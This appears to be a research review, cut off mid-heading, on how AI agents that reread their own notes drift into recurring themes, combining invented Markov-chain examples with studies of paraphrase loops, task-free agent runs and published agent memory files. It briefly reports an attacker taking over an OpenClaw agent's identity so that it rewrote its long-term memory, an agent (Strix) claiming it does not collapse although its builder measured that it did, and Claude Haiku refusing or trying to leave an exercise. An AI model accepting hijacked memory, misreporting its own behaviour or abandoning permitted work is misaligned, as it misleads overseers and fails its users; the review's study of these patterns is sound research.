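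| Invented case | p | q | Long-run share | Half-life in sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 0.9 | 0.05 | 33% | 4.3 |
| Theme persists more strongly | 0.99 | 0.05 | 83% | 11.2 |
| Basic case, outside input decides half the sessions | 0.475 | 0.05 | 9% | 0.8 |

The long-run share is very sensitive to p when p is close to one. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 changes a single session only a little, but in the long run it turns an occasional theme into the usual one. Outside input removes most of that difference. If it decides half the sessions for both agents, the share for the agent with p = 0.99 falls from 83% to 9%, about the same as for the agent with p = 0.9.

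None of these agents has an attractor in the strict sense. Runs that start from different first files reach the same chance of a mystical note, but each run keeps moving in and out of mysticism. To stay mystical, an agent would need a p of almost exactly one. An observer could easily think an agent had settled there, because the average mystical spell in the basic case lasts ten sessions.

The opposite mistake is also possible. With p = 0.999 and q = 0.001, the half-life is about 346 sessions. After a month of daily sessions, the first file would seem to decide everything, although its influence eventually disappears.

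Good changes fade with the same half-life as bad ones. If the owner deletes the mystical remarks once and changes nothing else, the agent returns to its old share of them at that rate.

### Why a growing log behaves differently

Many agents keep a log and add an entry to it every session without removing the old ones. The next entry then depends on the whole log. Let x now be the share of mystical entries in the log, and suppose, again as an invented example, that the next entry is mystical with probability

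f(x) = 3x² − 2x³

This is the chance that at least two of three entries picked at random from the log are mystical, so the agent behaves as if it sampled three old entries and followed the majority. The function is S-shaped in x. The next entry is less likely to be mystical than a randomly picked old entry when x is below one half, and more likely when x is above one half.

The share of mystical entries tends to stay level where f(x) = x, which happens at 0, ½ and 1. The balance at ½ is unstable because any excess of mystical entries makes further ones more likely, so the log ends up almost entirely neutral or almost entirely mystical.

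Early entries largely decide where the log settles. If three of the first four entries are mystical, the next one has an 84% chance of being mystical, compared with 16% if only one of them is. Adding one neutral entry lowers the mystical share from 75% to 60% in a log of four entries, but only to about 74% in a log of a hundred. Two agents with the same model and the same instruction can therefore settle in opposite places because of chance in the first week. This difference can't last in the two-state example, because either kind of note can always follow the other.

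Outside input also changes this result. If it again decides half the sessions, with a 5% chance of a mystical entry in each of those, the probability becomes ½f(x) + 0.025. This equals x only at about 2.6%, so the mystical end disappears. With this S-curve, outside input that decides more than a third of the sessions always leaves a single end.

But the log recovers slowly. If it holds a hundred mystical entries when the outside input begins, about three-quarters of its entries will still be mystical after a hundred more sessions. The agent with a single replaceable note would lose half the disturbance in less than one session.

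Kaplanski's experiments suggest the same. He let GPT-4o mini continue its own text for 30 steps and inserted a foreign passage partway through. The model saw either the full history or only the latest 12,000 characters, in which case the passage dropped out of view after 10 to 15 more steps. With a 400-token passage, about 36% of the runs with limited memory left their original kind of text and had not returned to it by the end, compared with about 50% of those with the full history. A 1,500-token passage raised the full-history figure to between 75 and 80%.

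The fair comparison is at 400 tokens, because Kaplanski didn't test longer passages with limited memory. Even with no inserted passage, two runs from the same start ended in different groups about 35% of the time by chance. Anyone comparing two notes files after a month needs to know this rate for their own agent before attributing a difference to the first note.

### Rewording, rewriting and passing texts on

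The models above assume a value for p or a shape for f. Experiments have observed what happens when a language model repeatedly processes its own last text, but none used an agent with a notes file.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had models paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the paraphrase, for 15 rounds. Each version came to resemble the one from two rounds earlier, so the wording alternated instead of drifting further and further. In one example, GPT-4o mini kept switching between saying that a filibuster "serves as a safeguard" and that it "acts as a protection".

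They scored this with

τ = 1 − average difference between each text and the text two rounds earlier

where the difference is the share of characters one would have to change. The score was 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.60 for Llama3-70B on English sentences. A high τ doesn't prove alternation, because a text that never changed would score a perfect 1. The better evidence comes from comparing every round with every other, which showed even rounds resembling even rounds and odd rounds resembling odd ones.

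The alternation continued when Wang and colleagues switched among four prompts or even four different models, so it doesn't depend on a conversation partner or a single set of weights. When the researchers showed the models the previous two versions and told them to differ from both, the models rotated among three versions instead of two. The two-state equation also produces alternation if a mystical note makes the next one less likely to be mystical, because p − q is then negative and the probability of a mystical note alternately rises and falls.

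Part of the stability came from Wang and colleagues' method of generating ten paraphrases at every round and passing on the most probable one. Choosing one at random weakened the cycle. They think cycles arise in tasks that a model can easily reverse, such as paraphrasing or translating back and forth. This limits what the result can tell us about notes, because nobody can recover 2,000 words of reasoning from a 150-word note. Also, although the wording of the filibuster sentence had settled after nine rounds, it was still about the filibuster and hadn't moved towards a favourite subject.

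Whether a loop settles can depend on the instruction. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) gave an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model a sentence about music connecting people and fed each output back to it for 50 rounds. Under one instruction, the model had to make the sentence slightly more fluent without changing its meaning. Under the other, it had to summarise the sentence and then negate its main idea.

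Consecutive sentences in the fluency loop had similarity scores between 0.82 and 0.95, where 1 means the same meaning, and similarity to the original levelled off near 0.75. In the negation loop, consecutive sentences mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.6, and Tacheny's method detected no stable group of sentences. He concludes that the instruction, rather than the model, determines whether a loop settles or keeps changing.

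That conclusion is too strong. The first instruction rules out any change of meaning and the second requires one, so the instructions themselves built in much of the difference. Tacheny tested only one model, so his experiment can't show that the model doesn't matter. Kaplanski used similar instructions with GPT-4o mini and got different patterns. His paraphrasing loop oscillated, and his summarise-and-negate loop collapsed into output with little variety. His wording and measurements also differed from Tacheny's, but the model probably matters too. Tacheny also used only one starting sentence, so he didn't test whether different starting sentences lead to the same outcome.

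In a third set of experiments, *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), Perez, Kovač and colleagues did vary the starting text. They passed 20 human-written texts along chains of 50 model instances. Each instance saw only an instruction and the previous instance's text, which makes this a notes-only handover without outside input. They used six models and three instructions: rephrase the text, take inspiration from it, or continue it. They measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts became.

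For each property they fitted a straight line:

final value = I + s × initial value

The chain settles at I / (1 − s), and 1 − s measures how strongly it is pulled toward that value. The equation is the same as in the two-state example, with I in place of q and s in place of p − q, except that one step covers 50 handovers. An s of 0.5 would mean that half of the initial difference remains after 50 handovers.

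Freer instructions drew texts more strongly toward a common value. The pull was strongest with "continue", weaker with "take inspiration" and weakest with "rephrase". If notes behave the same way, an agent free to write anything in its file will lose the influence of its first note sooner than one that must carry a record forward faithfully. The direction of change varied between models, even for length. GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o mini and Mixtral lengthened them.

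Results after one step were a poor guide to results after many. In one comparison, Mistral's texts were less toxic than Llama3-8B's after the first handover but much more toxic after nine. Testing an agent on only one session could mislead in the same way.

Perez and colleagues found an attractor in every condition, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Their method reports one whenever s is between −1 and 1, and a larger s would mean that differences grow, which can't continue for long on a scale with fixed ends. The method also fits a straight line, which allows only one resting point. For the two Llama3 models, positivity gathered around two separate values, so the single point calculated for them may describe few texts. Two clusters would form if early chance decides where each chain settles, but also if chains keep switching between two levels of positivity.

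### What the long run reveals about the model

Psychologists study such chains in iterated learning, where one person learns from examples, produces new ones, and passes only these to the next person. *Quantifying Human Priors over Social and Navigation Networks* (2024) credits Griffiths and Kalish with showing that, under certain assumptions, the chain ends up reflecting the learners' prior, or what they believed before they saw any examples.

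The argument is short. Let h be a belief and d the examples a learner sees. Each learner draws a belief from p(h | d), which is proportional to p(d | h) × p(h), and then produces new examples from p(d | h). Suppose the beliefs at some point in the chain already follow the prior p(h). The examples then follow p(d), their overall distribution, and the next learner's beliefs follow

Σ p(h | d) × p(d) = p(h)

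where the sum runs over all possible examples. The prior therefore reproduces itself, and if the chain can reach every belief from every other, it approaches the prior from any start.

*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) applied iterated learning to GPT-4. In one task, the model saw the results of ten coin flips and estimated how often the coin would land heads. A program then simulated ten new flips from that estimate and showed them to the model in a fresh prompt. Each chain of prompts started at 30, 50 or 70% heads. After 12 rounds, most of the 100 chains were near 0 or 100%, much as in experiments with people. Repetition had amplified a slight tendency to expect one-sided coins, hardly visible in a single answer, until it dominated the estimates.

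Across nine tasks, Zhu and Griffiths estimated that the chains needed between 1 and 11 rounds to settle. Their figure of one round for coin flips is doubtful, because they also describe a gradual shift towards the extremes. For the tasks on cause and effect, they used a test that mainly detects shifts to higher or lower values. If they also used it for coin flips, it could easily have missed estimates spreading out equally in both directions.

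A short message speeds up the loss of the starting point. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) cites a result for a simple model of language in which each learner gets a fixed number of examples. With n possible languages, the chain stops learning anything new after on the order of log n × log log n rounds. Squaring the number of languages slightly more than doubles the rounds. A 150-word limit on a file also restricts the length of the message, though the theorem doesn't cover free text.

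The theory makes a testable prediction about a notes loop. Suppose a third of an agent's notes are mystical when it starts from an empty file. If the loop only reveals the prior, about a third should still be mystical after many sessions. A much larger share would mean that rereading itself makes mystical notes more common.

The prediction will probably fail for some agents. In Zhu and Griffiths's chains, GPT-4 never saw its previous answer, only new data that a program had generated from it. An agent sees its own sentences and can copy them unchanged, so a phrase can survive for months even if the model has no strong tendency to write it. The theory also requires each learner to draw a belief at random according to its probability. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) distinguishes models that answer this way from models that decide deterministically. A model that always chooses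 its most likely answer can exaggerate its prior or get stuck near its starting point.

### Where real agents depart from the Markov chain

Most real agents keep more than one note. Claude Code's side files and Strix's dated insights can bring back a theme that disappeared from the main file weeks ago. So the current note alone isn't enough to predict the next one, and the half-life calculated from one session to the next is too short.

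The outside input is rarely an independent sample either, because part of it is the agent's own earlier writing or a consequence of it. A programming agent returns to code it wrote yesterday, and an agent that sends messages receives replies to them. Including the code and the correspondence in the state can restore the Markov property, but it makes the state too large for a simple calculation.

People also write some of what the agent reads, such as Claude Code's instruction files, and they can edit or delete the agent's notes. A fixed instruction to stick to build commands lowers both p and q in every session, so it should have a more lasting effect than cleaning up the notes once.

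The division into mystical and neutral notes is crude as well. A note with one remark about patience and a note entirely about patience both count as mystical, but the second is probably much more likely to lead to another mystical note. If themes build up gradually within the file, p rises during a spell, so the longer a spell lasts, the less likely it is to end. The notes then behave more like the growing log, even though each one replaces the last.

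Finally, p and q are specific to a model and its instruction. Wang, Tacheny, Perez, Zhu and Kaplanski all used models released in 2025 or earlier. An agent that runs for a year may switch to a new model several times. Each new model starts from notes written by a different one, and may treat the same remark about patience as an instruction, a curiosity or clutter.

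## What single agents do when left alone with their notes

The chains that paraphrased sentences or estimated coin flips repeated one small task. An agent with a notes file and no task can write about anything, so it is more like two instances in free conversation. Researchers have studied few such agents, and most of those had something besides their notes, such as their full history, a person to write to or a world to explore.

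### Ten cycles without a task

Szeider ran the most systematic study in 2025. His agents worked in cycles, each time reasoning, using tools and writing a closing response. The software immediately started the next cycle by feeding that response back through a template for reflection and planning. The agent could use tools to store notes under names it chose and later read, search or delete them. It could also use a tool to message a human operator, whose answer came back as the tool's result, but the operator couldn't write first.

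Szeider gave the agents no task, but in the prompt he described each one as "designed for continuous exploration" and instructed it to choose what to explore. He called the closing response "a private note to yourself in the next cycle" and finished with "Enjoy!" An agent that did nothing would have gone against these instructions.

Szeider ran six models three times each, always for 10 cycles, and sorted the 18 runs into three patterns:

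| Model | Built projects | Experimented on itself | Philosophised about its own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| All | 7 | 4 | 7 |

One o3 run kept to a single project. The agent began by reviewing how ant colonies find routes, then thought of a "negative" scent that steers ants away from bad routes. It turned this idea into an algorithm, worked out when a version with two routes would settle, and drafted a test program. It couldn't run code, so it spent the last cycle reasoning through the program and found four bugs.

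In one run, a Gemini agent experimented on itself by predicting its first action in the next cycle. It predicted that it would message the operator, but it first read its stored description of itself, which it didn't need because its full history was already in context. Afterwards it wrote of a strong pull back to its "core identity".

The boundaries between the patterns are blurry. Szeider counted one Grok run as project-building, although its project was a system for simulating emotions and he noted its philosophical undertones. A broader division, based on whether the agent made itself the main subject, is more reliable. The agent did so in 11 of the 18 runs, but in none of the six by OpenAI's models.

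Three runs are too few to show that a model is deterministic. Szeider uses the word for models whose three runs all followed one pattern, but if the runs were independent, a model that turned to its own nature only 37% of the time would still do so in all three about one time in twenty. The runs also had little room to differ, because they all began from the same prompt and Szeider set the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word, between 0 and 0.2 for all six models.

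The philosophical agents also turned inward in their first cycle. A subject present from the start is a favourite topic in the sense used earlier, and no run began on a different subject to test whether the agent would still turn inward. So the study gives good reason to think that models differ in what they do when left free, but it doesn't test for an attractor state.

### One Opus run from start to finish

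In the Opus 4.1 run that Szeider describes most fully, the agent began by remarking that it was both the experiment and the experimenter. It planned to study the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship with all its planks replaced is still the same ship.

In cycles 2 to 4, the agent applied the puzzle to itself and decided that its identity was more like a jazz improvisation than a ship. It then took up Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells in which a few simple rules produce complicated patterns, and suggested that its intentions might arise similarly. It next turned to Gödel's theorems on the limits of formal proof. When the operator questioned that connection, the agent conceded that it tended to make "aesthetic rather than rigorous connections" and moved on to scientific theories.

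In cycles 5 to 7, the agent considered integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the way a system combines information. It proposed that any consciousness it had would occur in separate cycles joined by memory. It then moved on to creativity and later to chaos theory, concluding that "we feel free because we're too complex to predict ourselves."

In the last three cycles, the agent discussed meaning, then the umwelt (a biologist's term for the world as a particular animal perceives it), and finally its exchange with the operator, which it described as a game. It asked what would count as winning. The operator replied that the game couldn't be infinite, "since I'm mortal". The agent ended with the idea that limits give things meaning, which Szeider considers the most significant insight of the run.

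The underlying subject stayed the same, but the material changed in nearly every cycle, and the writing didn't get shorter or start to repeat. Szeider reports no run by any model that ended in bliss or silence. Three runs are too few to conclude that Opus 4.1 can't reach bliss alone, since it did so in only about a third of Anthropic's two-speaker conversations.

Ten cycles include only nine rereadings, so a theme that builds up with each rereading had little chance to appear. A theme that builds up with the amount of text had some room, because the Opus agents wrote about 51,000 characters of responses per run on average, or roughly 8,000 words.

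### What the operator and the history contributed

The operator answered only when an agent wrote, but some agents wrote often. Sonnet 4 sent an average of 8.3 messages per run, Opus 4.1 sent 7.7, Gemini 5.3, GPT-5 2.3, Grok 2.0 and o3 0.7. The three models that wrote most about themselves were therefore talking with the operator for much of the run, while the models that built projects mostly worked alone.

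The operator's answers sometimes supplied the theme. The Opus run ended on mortality because the operator brought it up. In the Gemini run, the agent asked about its purpose, and the operator answered that the aim was to see "what emerges" when an agent has freedom. The agent then picked emergence as its first topic. It asked for examples, heard about the classic cases and the dispute over emergence in AI, and built its picture of itself from these. Perhaps it would have chosen the topic anyway, but we can't credit the choice to the model alone. The runs in which agents experimented on themselves may have depended most on the operator, because those agents treated the operator as a fellow researcher.

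The software could also have discouraged repetition. It compared the agent's reflections from cycle to cycle and sent advice when their similarity passed 70%, with a second level of advice at 80%. Similarity rarely got that high within 10 cycles. In a longer run, the advice would interfere just as an agent was settling, so anyone looking for an attractor would have to turn the advice off.

The full history is the larger problem. The Opus agents finished with about 32 stored notes on average and had written some 22,000 characters into them, but everything in those notes was also in the history, so the study can't separate the effects of the two. These agents kept what the previous section called a growing log, where the first entries weigh heavily. Szeider's runs began with a prompt about existing in cycles.

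### Reading someone else's past as one's own

After cycle 10, Szeider changed the model behind each agent and asked the agent to rate its own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (a mental life as rich as a human's). Another model had written the history, but the software presented it as the new model's own. Each of six models rated all 18 histories, which gave 108 ratings.

Some models rated themselves very differently when given another model's history. Grok 4 rated itself 1.0 on average with its own histories and 9.3 with Sonnet 4's. Gemini rated itself 8.3 with its own and 1.0 with o3's. GPT-5 rated itself between 1.0 and 1.3 with every history except Sonnet 4's, where its rating rose to 3.7.

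Each figure averages only three histories, and a whole transcript is far more text than a note. But a notes loop also depends on a model reading text about itself and then describing itself. If Grok's next self-description follows the tone of the last one so closely, a change in tone could persist from session to session. GPT-5 would probably return to its usual answer. Szeider asked for only one rating after each swap, so nobody knows whether the effect would build up.

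In the lecture *What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2026) describes a later experiment of his on the influence of a single sentence. Agents had to submit data to a checker that always rejected it, each time for a new reason. At every step they rated how unpleasant the situation was, from 1 to 7. Some had a tool that did nothing except return a message that their processing state was back at baseline. After using it, the four models tested lowered their ratings by 1.17 points on average, although the task was still impossible. A tool that returned a neutral status message had little effect.

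The agents in that experiment read the sentence moments after it appeared, in the middle of a task. A line in a notes file such as "I ended yesterday calm and grateful" might have the same influence on how an agent describes itself in the next session, but this is a guess. The possibility is a reason to doubt that an agent's written account of its moods records anything but earlier text. The task-free runs in the lecture are the same 18 as before, with 10 cycles each.

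### A shorter prompt gets much less

Szeider's agents all kept busy, but not every agent does when left free to choose. *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) analysed 750 runs in which ten models, most of them small, worked in an almost empty set of folders. The prompts were short and open, such as "Do what you want." Each run was a single session, so no notes passed between sessions, and the figures here cover at most the first 50 turns of each run.

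The agents produced a file or task of their own in only 16% of runs. They mostly looked around, and they reread files on about 14 turns per run. They spent about two turns per run on philosophical reflection.

Claude Sonnet 4 took part in both studies. It produced something in 10.7% of the runs in the empty folders, while Szeider's three Sonnet agents each wrote about 83,000 characters inquiring into themselves. The measures differ, because a run full of philosophy would count as producing nothing if the agent wrote no file and chose no task. Even so, two turns of reflection out of 50 is much less than ten cycles of it.

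The difference probably lies in the instructions and tools. An agent told that it exists in cycles, keeps memories and writes private notes to itself already has a subject to write about, which the short prompts didn't provide. Kozachek and Srivastava also used a higher temperature and generally weaker models, which may matter too. An experiment on what a notes loop does to an agent would have to vary the wording that introduces the notes.

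### Thirty rounds with nobody else

Strix, an assistant that runs on Claude Opus 4.5, and its builder ran a series of tests on other models. *What Happens When You Leave an AI Alone?*, a December 2025 post by Strix, describes the first. GPT-4o mini received the prompt "Follow your curiosity. There's no wrong answer" and ran for 30 rounds with no further input. It kept proposing things to explore but never started on any of them. Strix puts the share of collapsed output at 47%.

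Adding a description of who the model was supposed to be, including its values, purpose and way of speaking, lowered the share to 34%. The model then made choices and followed up on them. Adding the time of day or descriptions of sounds and weather helped less.

The next test contradicted much of this result. Strix tried two other identity texts: 651 lines of memory that an agent called Void had built up over months, and four invented lines about a persona called Sage. Both gave collapse rates of about 47 to 49%, no better than with no text at all. With Void's memories, the model wrote about consciousness, meaning and existence, while with Sage's four lines its philosophising was more practical. Strix concluded that an identity text influences the themes a model collapses into but doesn't prevent the collapse.

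That is a useful hypothesis for notes, because a notes file often contains just such a text. The evidence for it is weak, for several reasons. The first is the measurement. The post compares each output with the one before by a method known as TF-IDF, which gives every word a weight that rises with its frequency in the text and its rarity elsewhere. The similarity of texts a and b is then

sim(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

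where aᵢ and bᵢ are the weights of word i in the two texts. Two texts with the same words in the same proportions score 1, and two with no words in common score 0. Strix's *Collapse Dynamics* (2026), a page of research notes, defines a collapsed stretch as at least three messages in a row with a similarity above 0.9.

The rule detects repeated wording but not repeated ideas. A model that praised cosmic unity in new words each time would count as varied. Strix partly acknowledges this by listing repeated meaning among the things the measure misses. These experiments could therefore easily have overlooked the kind of convergence that Opus 4 is known for.

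The 47% figure is uncertain. In *The Boredom Experiments*, a longer account from January 2026, Strix gives 0.47 as the average similarity between consecutive outputs, and a few paragraphs later gives 47% as the share of collapsed output. Both could be true only if the other outputs shared almost no vocabulary, because nearly half of the comparisons would score above 0.9 and contribute about 0.42 to the average on their own. That doesn't fit the gradual slide into similar sentences that the account describes, so one of the two numbers is probably a mistake.

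Neither account gives the number of runs behind the GPT-4o mini results, and for the other models it ranges from 1 to 12. In a run of 30 messages, the gap between 47% and 34% is about four messages, which a single collapsed stretch could account for. Kaplanski's runs of this model often diverged by chance, so a difference this small means little.

### Other models, other ruts

The later tests covered more models, which got stuck on different things, none of them mystical. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, repeated the same linked-list code. Qwen3 without its reasoning mode kept offering more help. *Collapse Dynamics* reports that Claude Haiku refused to go on or tried to get out of the exercise.

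The clearest result is that Qwen3-8B spent about half its output in collapse when it answered directly and none when it wrote out its reasoning first, with three runs of each kind. This fits the earlier finding that models are less likely to repeat their own errors if they reason before answering. But the result may not carry over to other models. A 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model also reasoned at length about its assigned persona, then settled into converting hours to minutes and minutes to seconds.

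In a December post, Strix credited mixture of experts, a design in which the model uses only some of its parts for each word, with keeping models varied. Strix then compared two Qwen3 models with the same training data, and only the one with that design showed a collapsed stretch, over just 13 rounds. In January, Strix wrote that its earlier explanation didn't hold up. The remaining explanations are equally provisional, since most rest on similar numbers of runs.

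### Does Strix itself collapse?

The experiments began when Strix, their author, wrote that it doesn't collapse as ordinary models do, even when its owner is away and it wakes every two hours with no message to answer. The suggested reason was its memory, which gives it "something to be, not just something to do."

The post appeared on 24 December 2025. Over that same Christmas, according to its builder Kellogg, Strix "definitely collapsed when given nothing to do." He and Strix measured this with the Vendi score, which estimates how many really different texts a collection contains:

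V = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of similarities between the texts, divided by the number of texts. For thirty texts, V ranges from 1 if they are all identical to 30 if they have nothing in common. Kellogg gives no figures, so we don't know how far the score fell or how long the episode lasted. His report still deserves more weight than the agent's, because he measured the output from outside. In January Strix repeated that it didn't decay into loops, but admitted it couldn't tell whether it was collapsing.

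*Collapse Dynamics* advises developers to have agents save their state outside the context and reset the context at natural stopping points. But none of the experiments listed there compares a loop that clears its context with one that doesn't. They vary the model, the reasoning mode and the identity text. It is therefore untested whether writing notes, clearing the context and rereading the notes protects an agent from collapse. The one informal case is evidence against it, since Strix did all three throughout Christmas and still collapsed.

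Without clearing, Strix might have collapsed sooner or more completely, so the case doesn't show that clearing is useless. A fair test would run one model on the same prompt in two loops, one with its whole history and the other with a short note, and measure repeated meaning as well as repeated words.

### Repetition because the note left something out

An agent can also repeat itself because its notes contain too little. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, built an agent on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The agent proposed a task for itself, solved it and saved a summary in a file. The software then discarded the rest of the context, and the next run began from the file. This is close to a notes-only handover, except that the files the agent had made remained in its working folder.

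Without a person to guide it, the agent wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker, a temperature converter, a palindrome checker and several programs to test for perfect numbers and squares. Nachkov and colleagues point out that such exercises are common in models' training data. Sometimes the agent did not record that it had finished a task, or recorded the result without the task, and then proposed the same task in the next run. Asking it to record the task, the action and the outcome together produced the most varied series of tasks.

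Here the repetition came from the model's habits, and a good note interrupted it. In the two-state example, this means p is smaller than q. The prime-number checker is less likely to come up after a note that mentions it than after one that doesn't, because the agent reads the note as a list of things already done.

The agent also tended to forget advice. When a person asked for more novel tasks, it complied in the next run but didn't save the request, and the effect soon disappeared. This matches Kaplanski's result that new text changes a loop's later course mainly if the loop writes it down.

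The agent also didn't turn to its own nature. It could find its own prompt file when the question mentioned "the agent", and it could predict a user's next query by reading the program that ran it. It failed when the question was about itself, apparently without connecting the code in the folder to the model reading it. Nachkov and colleagues didn't expect it to make that connection without further training. They describe what they saw without counting runs, and we can infer little about Opus or GPT-5 from a model of this size. But their observations show that a notes loop alone doesn't make a model introspective.

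A far stronger model on the island described earlier used its notes in much the same way. The agent that Cloos and colleagues observed laying out patterns drew a figure in 25 consecutive sessions. It started each session by going through its list of earlier figures and choosing a new one, such as a spiral, an anchor, a butterfly, and then a sailboat to go with the anchor. The notes kept it from repeating a figure, and reading a list of drawings each time probably also kept it drawing. The agent converged if one counts its activity, which hardly changed, but not if one counts the figures it drew.

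One agent on the island also fell into something like silence. It built a spiral galaxy out of blocks, wrote that it was resting on the galaxy's edge, and replied with a single dot to each in a series of automatic prompts to continue. In later hours it went back to making patterns. Because of the hourly clearing, a quiet spell could carry over only if the agent wrote it into its files.

### A note that tells the agent to stop

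Some agents publish their notes, so individual cases can be followed over days or months. *memory.md* (Mneme, 2026) is the memory file of an agent that woke about six times a day, for up to 15 turns each time, with a few files and no evident task. Its entries cover three days in May.

On the first evening, Mneme noted that it existed between sessions only through writing. It planned to explore what sustains a self from one session to the next, and to try creating something as well as reflecting. It spent its sessions until the next evening examining its own nature, then resolved to stop. Four hours later it resolved again to stop, more firmly, writing that it was "abandoning the meta-philosophical loop." This time it added a list of things not to do, including rereading its own files and reflecting on them.

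The note partly worked. The next day's sessions took up the question of what makes understanding valuable and stayed with it. Mneme suggested that understanding is a form of connection with the thing understood, tested this idea on difficult cases and revised it. The theme had changed because a later session read and followed a written decision.

The new subject was close to the old one, though. The note had listed possible subjects, starting with a philosophical problem, and Mneme took up a philosophical problem in the next entries. A note that forbids a theme still puts it in front of the next session, and Mneme kept returning to the old theme to deny it. In one entry, it wrote that the investigation proved it could engage with a problem "independent of my own nature", and in another it congratulated itself on having made the transition.

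Three days of one agent's notes can't show how often such decisions succeed. They do show that rereading can do more than strengthen what is already in the file, because an agent can notice a pattern in its notes and write an instruction against it. Two instances in conversation can also do this, but an instruction in a file has the advantage that the agent rereads it at the start of every session, before writing anything.

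### A groove that took a hundred sessions to form

The longest record comes from Filae, an agent that works with a person named Dan and also has free sessions alone, in which it follows its own interests. *Drift Pattern Analysis* (2026) is Filae's own study of 1,907 journal entries from 23 days in January. About a tenth of the entries come entirely from the free sessions.

Consciousness carried over from one free session to the next more often than any other topic, in 24 pairs of sessions. Filae compares this with the conversations between Claude instances and argues that it reached the same attractor with no other speaker to encourage it. If the comparison held, this would be the most direct support for convergence in a notes loop.

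Filae had more than 217 free sessions in this period, so if the count refers to neighbouring sessions that share the topic, 24 pairs is about one in nine. That is a recurring interest, which is much weaker than a state that the agent reaches and stays in. Each session also began with a document about Filae's character, its memories and the context for free time, and the second most persistent topic was a project on what kind of mind Filae is. Filae concedes that good priming could produce the same pattern.

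*On Disruption Scores* (2026), a second analysis in April, covered 345 free sessions. It compares the topics of the five sessions before each session with those of the five after it. The score is one minus the similarity, calculated with the formula above but using topics instead of words. It is 0 if the topics stay in the same proportions and 1 if no topics carry over.

| Sessions | Average score | Filae's description |
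|---|---|---|
| 8–111 | 0.87 | Early exploration |
| 112–212 | 0.49 | Identity and consciousness |
| 263–312 | 0.72 | Recovery |
| 313–355 | 0.59 | Mixed |

In the second period, Filae kept returning to the same questions about persistence and identity. Dan noticed and told it. Filae later tried to break the pattern, partly by mapping its interests and moving into new subjects, and the score rose. The score then fell again somewhat, and sessions 344 to 350 were all about the governance of AI agents. Over the whole record, identity was a topic in only 6.4% of free sessions, while ATProto, the technology behind the social network Bluesky, came up in 38%.

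Filae's preoccupation with identity was therefore real but temporary, and a person helped to end it. An attractor in the strict sense would have drawn the agent back to the same theme, but Filae moved on to a different one. This looks more like the long spells in the two-state example, or like a growing log that new input slowly dilutes. We can't tell which explanation is right from a single agent whose memories, prompts and projects were all changing.

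Filae also misread what had happened in January. In the first analysis, it noticed that the label "outward-curiosity" had disappeared from its entries, and it took this to mean that curiosity had become too natural to need a name. According to the April scores, those were the weeks when its interests had narrowed most. Each session looked rich enough by itself, and only a comparison across sessions revealed how similar they were.

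Filae's topics varied widely for about the first hundred free sessions before they narrowed. That timing matters for every other study here. Szeider's runs of 10 cycles and Mneme's three days would have ended well before any such narrowing.

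## What happens to the notes when the agent has work and surroundings

Filae's interests narrowed in free sessions, when it had no task. Most agents that keep notes have tasks, people and events to deal with, and in the formal model above, such outside input made a lasting theme much less likely. But work also fills the notes with material that can keep recurring, such as a user's preferences, a list of chores or a description of the agent's own character.

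### What three working agents wrote down

OpenClaw is an open-source program that gives a language model a memory, tools and a schedule. In February 2026 a group of researchers ran six OpenClaw agents on the chat service Discord and invited colleagues to test and attack them. According to *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, the software loaded files on the agent's character, instructions and user on every turn, and the agent could edit all of them. The agent also kept a log for each day and a long-term memory file, which loaded only in private sessions.

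According to Agents of Chaos' *How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026), a record of the file edits, three of these agents made 707 edits in 335 sessions over 22 days. Only 71 of the edits changed a long-term memory file, or about one for every five sessions and one per agent per day. One agent, Ash, had 4,838 turns in three sessions on one day and ran 48 sessions on another, so the number of days is a poor measure of how often an agent reread its notes.

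The record averages more than 100 sessions per agent, which is long enough for a narrowing like Filae's to appear. But an edit count can't reveal one, because adding a phone number and rewriting the whole file each count as one edit.

The agents wrote daily logs, task lists, plans for posting on Moltbook (a social network for AI agents) and long essays. Ash, running on Kimi K2.5, wrote a 13,000-word analysis of Moltbook. Doug and Mira, both running on Claude Opus 4.6, wrote an essay together about how autonomous agents think. That subject resembles what Claude instances discuss in self-play, but Doug and Mira were in contact with each other, so their essay isn't evidence about a lone agent.

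According to the record, no researcher prompted these essays. But Shapira and colleagues report that people started most of the agents' actions, and that the agents usually asked for detailed instructions even when told to act on their own. The reflective note-taking also came partly from the software, OpenClaw, whose default instructions are to write down significant events, thoughts, opinions and lessons, and to review daily files for anything worth moving into long-term memory.

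Much of what happened in one session never carried over to later ones. One night Ash discussed its broken email with a researcher. Eight hours later, in another channel, it told him it had no memory of the conversation. He pasted in the transcript, and Ash apologised for the mistakes in it. Shapira and colleagues call memory across sessions "fairly unreliable", which would have given a theme fewer chances to recur.

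Other people can also change the notes. On 11 February an attacker took over Ash's identity, and Ash rewrote its long-term memory under the name Amber. Ash got its old name back in a later session, but the record shows no rewrite of the long-term memory in that session. An agent's name and its memory are separate text, so repairing one doesn't automatically repair the other.

### New moral rules in a simulated desert

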